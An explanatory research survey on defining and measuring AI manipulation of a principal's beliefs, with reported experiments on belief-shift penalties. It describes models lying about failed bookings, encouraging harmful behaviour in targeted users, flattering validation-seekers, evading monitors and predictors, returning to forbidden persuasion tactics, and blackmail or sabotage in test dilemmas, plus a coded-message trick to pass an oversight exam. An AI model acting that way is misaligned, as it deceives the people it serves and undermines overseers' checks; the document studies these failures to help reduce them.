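In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong proposes rewarding an AI for explanations that people can use. The AI explains something to a person, who then answers a yes-or-no question drawn at random from a very long list. The AI earns its reward if the answer is right. Nobody could memorise so many answers, so the AI should do best by teaching the person how to work them out. A second AI, which hasn't seen the new evidence, phrases each question so that the person can understand it. The list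 includes the negation of every question, so always answering "no" doesn't help. The exam can be rare if the first AI can't predict when it will happen.

A principal given the selective briefing would do badly on exam questions that depended on the missing safety test. But a commenter described a way to pass without understanding anything. The first AI could have the principal memorise a coded message as a series of imagined objects. The second AI could then translate a question about proteins into a question about whether the third object has a warm colour. Armstrong accepted that this might work, though both AIs would need to know the exact code. Even without such tricks, the exam doesn't detect flattery, because flattery doesn't change the principal's factual answers. It also can't show whether the teaching should have changed what the principal wants.

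### Does manipulation have a precise definition?

Byrnes suspects that there is no sound distinction between the two. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the everyday idea of manipulation to a mistaken picture of free will, in which people's choices have no earlier cause. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, people attribute the action to Bob's will and say that he manipulated the other person. But every choice has earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing and what other people have said. The better an AI can predict how these causes affect someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really that person's own.

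Byrnes also thinks that people often choose between "counsel" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence. For example, authors write books about how to "win friends and influence people", not how to "manipulate" them. So an AI's desire to avoid manipulation is a weak safeguard on its own. If the AI also wanted some outcome, it could gradually change people's norms to favour that outcome and regard each step as helpful counsel.

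The argument doesn't prove that a precise definition is impossible. One commenter described a form of deception without mentioning free will, in which a speaker gives someone false or partial information and the resulting beliefs lead that person to act in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. Byrnes agrees that there can be a precise idea close to a confused one. Byrnes discussed free will only to show that people shouldn't assume a precise definition exists, as they could for an everyday object like a sock. The case against a precise definition then rests mainly on the failure of the proposals Byrnes reviews, and a better proposal could still appear.

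John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect one. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones and passing these to parts of itself, which may divide them again. Any part could often reach its own subgoal more easily by getting other parts to drop theirs and help. If the parts did this all the time, the system couldn't solve complicated problems, so any capable general intelligence must stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses there is a natural way to do this, which people may already use without knowing, but admits that the argument doesn't show what it is.

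Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and needs to dry a wet wool sweater in ten minutes. A part of the mind devoted to drying might choose the hottest dryer setting, notice that this would shrink the sweater, and delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks people don't do this because the goal of looking nice stays in the background and affects which plans seem good, not because they have a rule against manipulation. It's like focusing on one area of a large painting while interpreting it in light of the rest. The familiar lesson for AI would then be to keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop ideas that would offend them.

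Wentworth replied that the drying part would more plausibly take over attention meant for other goals, and that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed, but pointed out that people later notice the failure and learn from it.

Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, the proposed solution may not protect people. A part receives its subgoal from a larger plan, so there is an original goal to preserve. A principal who is still working out what to care about has no such goal, which is why the teaching case is hard. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that wants only paperclips would resist any change to that goal, but wouldn't learn from this how to treat people who don't yet know what they want.

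Another commenter suggested that parts that discovered a trick for overwriting goals would first protect themselves against it. Eventually, the only influences left would be those a reasoner doesn't want to block, such as evidence, explanations and open disagreement. This suggests defining manipulation as influence that people would make themselves immune to if they understood it and knew how. The principal would presumably keep listening to warnings and lessons but block selective briefings, and probably flattery, so the definition fits all four cases. Calculating a penalty based on this definition would require predicting what the principal would block if they fully understood the agent's methods, which nobody can observe.

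### Asking the principal

Some commenters would let the principal define manipulation. The principal could tell the AI to avoid anything the principal would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. For example, if an AI that likes pink ponies admits that it plans to present possible futures in a way that makes ponies look good, the principal can allow or forbid this. A critic replied that the AI could still influence which questions the principal asks, or choose plans whose honest descriptions sound harmless.

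Consent in advance isn't fully reliable evidence that influence is honest, since some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by their coach or therapist. Approval afterwards is worse evidence, because a brainwashed person may be glad of the brainwashing. It may be better to ask for the principal's approval after they learn how the agent chose its words but before they act. Sunstein observes that people who have been manipulated tend to feel betrayed when they learn the full context. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

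A penalty could target how much the agent's influence depends on concealment. In the project report example, the report of selected facts raises the principal's credence to 0.7, but the credence falls to 0.4 if the principal learns what the agent left out. The penalty would apply to the difference of 0.3. The honest warning incurs no penalty, because the credence is 0.4 both before and after disclosure. The difference is 0.1 for silence and 0.4 for the slanted report. These differences match the distances from a baseline set by what the evidence supports, so the honest warning again scores best when λ is above 10.

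Designers could extend the comparison to flattery by looking at the principal's decision instead of their credence, and checking whether the principal still approves the larger budget after learning what the praise was for. Open nagging would pass this test because it hides nothing. The method also needs a complete and honest disclosure. An agent that writes the disclosure can slant it as easily as the report, so someone else has to know what the agent left out and why.

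## How can a change of belief be measured?

To penalize an agent for changing a principal's beliefs, designers need to measure how much the agent changed them. Even with silence as the baseline, they must determine both what credence the principal holds after the agent's message and what credence the principal would have held without it. They can ask the principal, compare randomly chosen groups of people, infer beliefs from choices, or have a model predict the shift. Researchers have tried all four, mostly in experiments where a chatbot tries to persuade paid volunteers.

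### Turning two credences into one number

The simplest distance between two credences is the absolute difference, as in the project report example. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Harms suggested for values. For a single claim it is

D = b · ln(b / b₀) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b) / (1 − b₀)),

where b is the credence after the message and b₀ is the baseline. The choice matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the principal puts the chance of a fatal accident at 1%, and the agent truthfully reports that it is 10%. The table compares this warning with a false reassurance that moves the principal the other way, and with a shift of the same size on an evenly balanced question.

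| Message | Baseline credence | Credence after | Absolute difference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning about the accident | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| False reassurance about the accident | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.071 |
| Message on a balanced question | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.016 |

Under the divergence, the agent's penalty for the warning is twice its penalty for the reassurance and nine times its penalty for the message on the balanced question. If designers swap b and b₀ in the formula, the reassurance gets a larger penalty than the warning. The divergence can be infinite in either order. With the formula as written, it is infinite if the principal starts out certain that no accident can happen and the agent raises any doubt. A questionnaire that lets people answer "0%" will sometimes produce such cases.

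The divergence has an advantage over adding up absolute differences when a message affects several claims. Suppose the principal thinks the regulator will approve the project if and only if it is safe. Adding up the differences for "it is safe" and "the regulator will approve it" penalizes the agent twice for one change of mind, while the divergence between the principal's complete sets of credences penalizes the agent once. But a complete set includes a probability for every combination of claims, and twenty yes-or-no claims have more than a million combinations.

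### Asking before and after

In Shen and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the second rating differed from the first, whether up or down, by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. Some of that difference is probably noise, because people rarely give the same number twice. If each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings of an unchanged belief would differ by about 11 points on average. A real shift of 3 points would raise that average by only a quarter of a point, so a penalty on the measured change would hardly discourage gentle persuasion.

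Random errors cancel out if the researchers keep track of direction. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, define a *belief shift* as

a · (x_after − x_before),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. They also record a *belief switch* whenever someone crosses the midpoint of the scale. Each of their 304 American participants rated 24 claims before and after reading an AI's response. Half were factual claims and half were opinions. The responses varied in how much evidence they gave and in whether their tone was hesitant, neutral or emphatic.

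The neutral tone moved people most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for the emphatic tone and 10.6 for the hesitant one. More evidence added about 3.7 points in the researchers' statistical model. Evidence and a neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides. The emphatic tone had no significant effect on switching, so a designer who counted only switches could conclude that it had no more influence than the hesitant tone.

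These results show a problem with penalizing belief shift. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and people's share of correct answers rose from 63% to 80%. Its responses shifted people's beliefs by 15.4 points on these claims and by 10.9 points on opinions. The penalty would therefore have been larger for correcting factual beliefs than for swaying opinions, and the AI could have reduced it by leaving out evidence and sounding unsure.

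In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position. Misunderstanding explains some of this. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, and three quarters of those who did moved away from its actual position. A penalty on absolute change would count these shifts as influence, while a penalty on Wu and colleagues' signed measure would count them as negative influence and so reward the agent for being misunderstood.

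Asking people what they believe can also change their answer. Someone who has to explain a belief may notice gaps in their reasons for it, so their baseline rating may depend on whether they give it before or after explaining. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how dialogues with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, tests this by varying the order. With a principal, the wording could matter even more. Asking how likely the agent is to be hiding a failed safety test might make the principal suspicious, even if nothing the agent said had done so.

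Ratings taken only before and after a conversation also can't show which part of it changed someone's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) therefore uses a numerical belief rating after every turn. Designers could use such ratings to apply the penalty to a particular message, but each extra question gives the principal another chance to reconsider.

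### Comparing groups

Comparing a person's ratings before and after a conversation doesn't separate the agent's influence from other causes of change, so researchers randomly assign people to talk to the agent or do something else. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine such experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side over at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

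The researchers counted a *flip* when someone who had leaned against the favoured side crossed the midpoint to join it. They counted a *strengthening* when someone who was neutral or already leaned towards that side moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement. The table gives the share of eligible participants in each group, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
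|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flip | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthening | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment: flip | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: strengthening | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Supplement: flip | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement: strengthening | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Almost a third of the people who could flip on policy did so after reading a few cards. Without the group that read cards, the model would have seemed responsible for all of the flips. On supplements, the model with only a goal strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did. But the cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how persuasive a conversation is relative to one-sided written arguments. A penalty that uses silence as its baseline would need a group that received no arguments.

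The model's use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how much it changed people's beliefs. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet neither flips nor strengthenings of belief differed significantly between the two groups. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of belief, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, the results are consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that scores for manipulative language are barely related to changes in belief.

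Beliefs also moved more than behaviour. The model raised the share of people willing to sign a petition on the policy from 34% to about 40%, but had no significant effect on donations. In the investment experiments, it raised the share who risked a bonus on their chosen strategy from 52% to around 61%, a much smaller increase than in belief flips. It had no significant effect on what people did about supplements. A penalty on changing beliefs would therefore apply to many changes that people don't act on, at least not straight away.

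### From groups to one principal

Random assignment shows how much an agent shifts people's beliefs on average, but not what any one person would otherwise have believed. In the policy experiments, 46% of people flipped after talking to the model given only a goal, and 31% flipped after reading the cards. At one extreme, everyone who would have flipped after reading the cards would also have flipped after talking to the model, and another 14% would have flipped only after talking to the model. At the other extreme, the two methods worked on entirely different people, so none of the 46% would have flipped after reading the cards. The data fit both extremes and everything in between. The probability that the conversation made the difference for a given person who flipped after talking to the model could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

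A penalty on an agent that serves one principal should depend on how much that principal's beliefs change. The average change among volunteers who read the agent's messages may not apply to the principal, because people differ. The Indian participants' results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and a board that knows its own project well may differ from volunteers even more.

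The designers could instead randomise which questions about the project the agent comments on, then compare how far the principal's credences move on those questions and on the others. This works only if the questions are unrelated. If the agent comments only on costs, but this also changes what the principal thinks about the schedule, the comparison will underestimate the agent's influence.

Small shifts across many claims are especially hard to detect. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 22 points, as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiment, reliably detecting an average shift of 8 points takes about 120 people in each group, and detecting a shift of 2 points takes about 1,900. An agent that moved fifty beliefs by 2 points each might change the principal's whole view of a project without any single shift being detectable.

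Slow changes cause a similar problem. Shen and colleagues took their second rating right after the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the change would last. An argument that people reject at first but come to accept over the next month would have looked harmless. Designers could wait a month before calculating the penalty, but by then the principal would have heard from many other people, so the agent's share of the change would be harder to isolate.

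### What remains after disclosure

An October 2026 experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured a chatbot's influence by revealing it to some participants. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels under its replies named the kind of pressure it was using, and these participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim.

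People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, while those who saw the labels moved 3.3. The researchers describe this as a 78% reduction, but the 12-point difference is more reliable, because the software offered each person the statements on which their ratings of belief and confidence were lowest. People who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one next time, even without any influence. If this effect accounted for 3 points in each group, the labels removed nearly all of the chatbot's influence.

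A penalty on influence that depends on concealment would need a comparison much like this one. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether similar warnings would also make people dismiss an honest adviser. If they would, honest advice would also appear to depend on concealment.

The labels were also more accurate than designers could usually expect. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and took the labels from its plan. An agent trying to avoid a penalty would have no reason to supply an honest plan. The researchers had first tried using a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

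Participants also rated their confidence in their beliefs, and these ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups. Credence and confidence can change separately. A principal might keep a credence of 0.5 that a project is safe while becoming surer that the evidence is evenly balanced, and would then need more evidence to change their mind. A penalty based only on changes in credence would not count this increase in confidence.

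### Reading beliefs from choices

Designers could avoid questionnaires by watching what the principal does. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants approved or rejected a budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued it was too high. The researchers counted how many switched from approval to rejection. This measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it still relies on stated decisions about a hypothetical budget.

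A choice usually shows only whether a credence is above or below some threshold. Suppose the principal gains 1 if a safe project continues and loses 9 if a dangerous one does. Continuing is worthwhile only if the principal's credence that the project is safe is above 0.9. An agent could raise that credence from 0.5 to 0.85 without changing the decision, so a measure based on decisions would show no influence. If a further small increase took the credence above 0.9, the measure would attribute all of the agent's influence to that increase.

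Choices also depend on both beliefs and values. If the principal cancels the project one week and continues it the next, the agent may have raised the principal's credence above the threshold of 0.9. Or the agent may have left the credence at 0.85 but persuaded the principal that an accident would be only half as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 0.82.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) address the related problem of learning people's values from their ratings of an AI's behaviour, which are misleading when people misunderstand what the AI did. In an earlier experiment, for example, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only hovering in front of it. Designers who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward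 that instead of hovering.

In Lang and Forré's model, people judge behaviour by a list of features. Each feature ω is present to some extent λ(ω), but after observing the AI, the person believes that it is present to an extent ε(ω). If R(ω) is how much the person values the feature, then

the person's rating = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω),

the behaviour's real value to the person = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω).

Lang and Forré use known beliefs to work out R. A penalty would need ε itself, the mapping from observations to beliefs. Designers who knew this mapping for every observation could calculate what the principal would believe after a slanted report and after silence, and penalise the difference.

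The main theory assumes that designers know which features the person cares about, to what extent each is actually present, and what the person believes after each observation. It also assumes that people value behaviour by adding up its features. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates computer programs on four features, one of which is whether they contain a security flaw. If the evaluator never notices a flaw, the ratings are compatible with any attitude to flaws, including approval. Under the theory's assumptions, adding a single program whose flaw the evaluator does notice is enough for designers to determine that attitude, even if the evaluator still misses the flaw in another program.

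Inferring beliefs from ratings is harder, because one rating combines several beliefs. If the evaluator values a working program at 5 and a security flaw at −5, a rating of 0 could mean that they think the program works but has a flaw, or that it doesn't work and has none.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs this precisely. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity about values. They suggest building one from the internal workings of a capable AI. To make it share a person's blind spots, designers might instruct the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the AI. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. An AI told to imitate people's mistakes may still represent the truth internally, and its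 internal workings would then reflect what the person should have believed.

### Predicting the shift

A model that could predict beliefs would solve the problem of having only one principal, since designers could use it to estimate what that principal would have believed if the agent had said nothing. Shen and colleagues tested a simpler kind of prediction, in which four language models predicted each participant's second rating from the first rating and the transcript of the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

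That is far better than the near-zero correlations for most of the manipulation detectors, but the predictions were still too inaccurate to set a penalty for an individual conversation. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change every time would have been off by 15.7, the average size of the actual shifts. The other three models were off by between 15.6 and 16.6. The models' predictions captured to some extent who would shift and in which direction, but not how far. Giving the models each participant's age, personality and moral values made little difference.

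The test also left out the more difficult half of the problem, which is predicting what the same person would have said without the conversation. Nobody can check that prediction, whereas Shen and colleagues could check theirs against the second rating every participant gave. Designers could compare a model's average prediction for people who have no conversation with the ratings of a group that had none, but a model can be right on average and wrong about a particular principal.

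A predictor may also become less accurate once an agent's score depends on it. Suppose an agent has twenty drafts of a report, each of which would raise the principal's credence by 20 percentage points. The predictor is right on average, but its errors on the drafts are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agent sends the draft with the smallest predicted shift, that prediction will average about 1 point, while the principal's credence will rise by 20. This gap between the predicted and actual shift grows with the number of drafts, and it arises even if the agent doesn't understand the predictor or intend to fool it.

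An agent that learned what the predictor tends to miss could do this more efficiently. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its arguments to the person, with a correlation of 0.54. All four models' predictions were least accurate when the chatbot tailored its arguments but had a benign aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to predict. If so, a penalty based on such predictions would push an agent towards subtler methods. To detect this shift, designers would have to keep asking real people what they believe after reading a random sample of the reports the agent sends.

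## What has happened when such penalties were used in training?

One early experiment came close to the proposal, but it penalised changes in people's preferences instead of their beliefs. It used recommenders, which choose the items in a user's feed and score well when the user likes them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender that plans ahead can raise its score by shifting users towards the easier ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders with and without a penalty for causing such shifts.

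### Penalising changes in taste

The penalty requires a forecast of how a recommender will change its users. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's preferences as those that best explain the user's choices, given an assumed rule for how people choose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, it predicts the user's next choice, adds that choice to the record as if it had happened, and repeats.

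The researchers then compare the forecast with two "safe shifts". In the first, the user's initial preferences don't change. In the second, they change as they would if the system showed items at random, which stands in for having no recommender, much as the null policy stands in for inaction. E is the user's total engagement with the items they choose, judged by the preferences they have at each step. E₀ is the value of the same items judged by the user's initial preferences, and Eₙ is their value judged by the preferences the user would have had with random items. The distances from the two safe shifts are E − E₀ and E − Eₙ. Both are large if a user comes to love videos they would otherwise have found dull.

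The penalised recommender maximises the three quantities with equal weight. This is the same as subtracting a third of each distance from engagement:

E − ⅓(E − E₀) − ⅓(E − Eₙ) = ⅓(E + E₀ + Eₙ).

Here the penalty and the reward have the same unit, so the weight is easier to interpret than the λ in the project report example.

All the users were simulated because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. The users' choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave a far-sighted recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows results for recommenders trained directly on these users.

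| Recommender | Engagement (E) | Judged by initial preferences (E₀) | Judged by preferences under random items (Eₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by giving people things they would originally have found worthless. With the penalty, its engagement was 30% lower, but the sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the recommender was optimised for that sum. Users' actual preferences also stayed closer to the safe shifts, which is stronger evidence.

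In the last row, the penalised recommender's items suited the users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the distance from the initial preferences was negative and the penalty term raised the score. As a side effect, a recommender with this objective can gain by choosing items that suit users' earlier preferences better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is partly why they combined several measures.

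They also trained recommenders entirely on the network's forecasts, as a company would have to. On the "real" simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36, so training on forecasts worked almost as well. The forecasts ranked the two correctly and were nearly right about the penalised recommender, at 15.15, but greatly overestimated the score of the manipulative, unpenalised one, at 7.17.

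### Penalising distance from the truth

The closest experiment with beliefs is in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Two language models talk to each other in four tasks, and in each task one model has a reason to mislead the other. In the task the researchers later used for training, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows that the house has a garage and a basement but is not big, has no backyard and is not in a quiet neighbourhood.

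Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is how much further the listener ends up from the truth:

misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth before) / number of the speaker's messages.

The distance adds up the errors in the listener's credences on all the facts, and a language model estimates those credences from the conversation. Unlike a penalty that uses silence as the baseline, this measure rewards the speaker for correcting mistakes. The table shows what else it rewards if the buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 on each of the five facts and fully believes whatever the seller says. It leaves out the division by the number of messages, which is the same in each case.

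| What the seller says | Buyer's distance from the truth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the house | 2.5 | 0 |
| The truth about all five facts | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only that there is a garage and a basement | 1.5 | −1 |
| The same, plus a false claim of a backyard | 2 | −0.5 |
| The truth about those two and lies about the rest | 3 | +0.5 |

The seller scores highest by being fully honest, but mentioning only the attractive facts also scores better than silence. So does adding a lie to those facts, because two truths outweigh one falsehood. This holds even if the lie is about the backyard and the buyer cares most about the backyard. A designer could weight the facts by their importance to the listener, but would then need to know what the listener wants.

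Abdulhai and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement by having 20 people rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788. Measures based on a language model's judgement of individual statements did worse, with correlations between 0.584 and 0.672. The size of the listener's belief changes, whatever their direction, came close at 0.738, and the gap could be due to chance with so few conversations. This is weaker support for a belief-shift penalty than it looks, because the speaker had something to gain from misleading the listener in all four tasks, so large shifts were probably often misleading ones. In a lesson, the listener's beliefs would also change a lot but would become more accurate, so belief change would be high while belief misalignment would be low.

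The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions only to do the task, some only to reduce misalignment, and one to do both. The table gives the main results on the house task for two reinforcement learning methods, KTO and PPO.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard version trained to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
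| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Misalignment fell from 0.49 in the standard instruction-following model to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. These scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the raw measure can be negative, so 77.6% isn't the share of false beliefs that training removed. Task reward was about a quarter lower than the standard model's. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, which seems generous. But honesty may not have caused the loss, because the KTO model trained only on the task did just as badly. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering task reward.

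The best run had no task reward, so the seller gained nothing from a false belief during training and had no incentive to get around the penalty. That run therefore doesn't test the problem that worried Soares and colleagues. The version trained with both rewards is a closer test, and it ended up about as honest as the one trained on misalignment alone. But neither learned to do the task better than the original model, so the task reward may have had little influence on training.

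This training is hard to replace with an instruction. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to be truthful, its misalignment on the house task was 0.75, compared with 0.67 without the instruction. The same approach helped Google's Gemma model, whose score fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) had earlier based a reward on readers' beliefs, without a persuasion task. A model writes a text, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a question, and the model scores well if the forecast is accurate. Using people or a large language model as readers would be slow, so a smaller trained network makes the forecasts. The training also discourages the writing model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't exploit the network's mistakes. Both methods depend on somebody knowing the right answers, as does a baseline set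 by what the evidence supports.

### What models learn from approval

Training on people's reactions can make a model worse if the training objective has no term for honesty. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and it learned to encourage that behaviour.

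Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they rarely contained the cues that set off the behaviour.

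The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and in one version to turn them into negative examples, which is much like a penalty. No version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but training again favoured behaviour that the monitor missed, and the model learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

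A November 2026 experiment shows that the harm can spread beyond the users who reward it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the share of simulated users in training who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model couldn't see which users these were. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute and the community gives a verdict. The original model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were in the right. Each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points.

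The model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it took anyone's side more readily. Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault, false reassurance rose by 11 percentage points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 for those who didn't. When the model could see users' goals during training, it mostly targeted particular users, as in the earlier study. It reassured validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

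A belief-shift penalty would probably not stop this behaviour, because agreeing with people who already think they are in the right doesn't change their beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure would also score the reassurance at zero, but it would reward the model for correcting them. That measure would need an agreed answer about who is at fault, though, and a forum's verdict is a rough substitute for one.

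Another approach changes when people give feedback. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training a shopping assistant on customers' immediate satisfaction gives it an incentive to raise their expectations too high. The method therefore simulates what happens after the purchase before asking for feedback. By then, a customer who was promised a feature the product lacks will have noticed. This reduces what the assistant gains from creating false beliefs and doesn't require measuring those beliefs, but it works only for mistakes that show up in the simulated outcome.

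### Training that rewards persuasion

Some developers want models that persuade, for example in negotiations, so they can't just remove the reward for changing minds. In the courtroom game, penalizing manipulative tactics cut their number by more than half but also made the prosecutors much less persuasive. Wei and colleagues found that, over 200 steps of training with the penalty, the average rise in the juror's credence grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Without the penalty, and with a simpler prompt, it had grown by 76% and 132% in 100 steps.

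Some of this loss occurred because the models lacked skill at honest persuasion. When the researchers fine-tuned them on non-manipulative arguments from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, before applying the same penalty, persuasion grew by 31% and 49%, and the number of manipulative tactics fell further, by 72% and 61%. It may therefore help to combine a penalty with examples of an alternative that works.

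Teaching the prosecutors which tactics were manipulative reduced manipulation much less than penalising them did. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a full list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, which reduced manipulation at first. As training continued, the prosecutors went back to the forbidden tactics, sometimes after correctly noting in their reasoning that these were forbidden. In a separate test, the researchers trained the prosecutors to recognise invented evidence. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this but used about as many manipulative tactics as before.

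*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures a simulated listener's beliefs during a conversation and rewards the persuader for changing them. This produced better persuaders than a reward based only on the final outcome. The same measurement could be used to penalize belief shifts instead. Researchers could therefore run the missing experiment on simulated listeners now, combining a strong task reward with a belief-shift penalty.

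The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. It warns that training for truthfulness can reward subtler deception, and that training for users' wellbeing requires choosing between what users want now and what they would want after reflection. The experiments above mostly support this assessment, though the results with filtered conversations and clean demonstrations are more encouraging.

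### Does the lesson generalise?

A model that stops misleading simulated house buyers may still mislead a principal about its own project. There is some evidence that bad habits generalise. After training in the courtroom game, Wei and colleagues' larger prosecutor made more than twice as many false claims when it sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks it had not been trained on. Abdulhai and colleagues measured their improvement on the task they had trained for, so their result shows much less about whether good habits generalise too.

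Work at Anthropic on a different kind of misbehaviour suggests they may not. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models could reach a goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

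But training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the problem from the test without removing much of it. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

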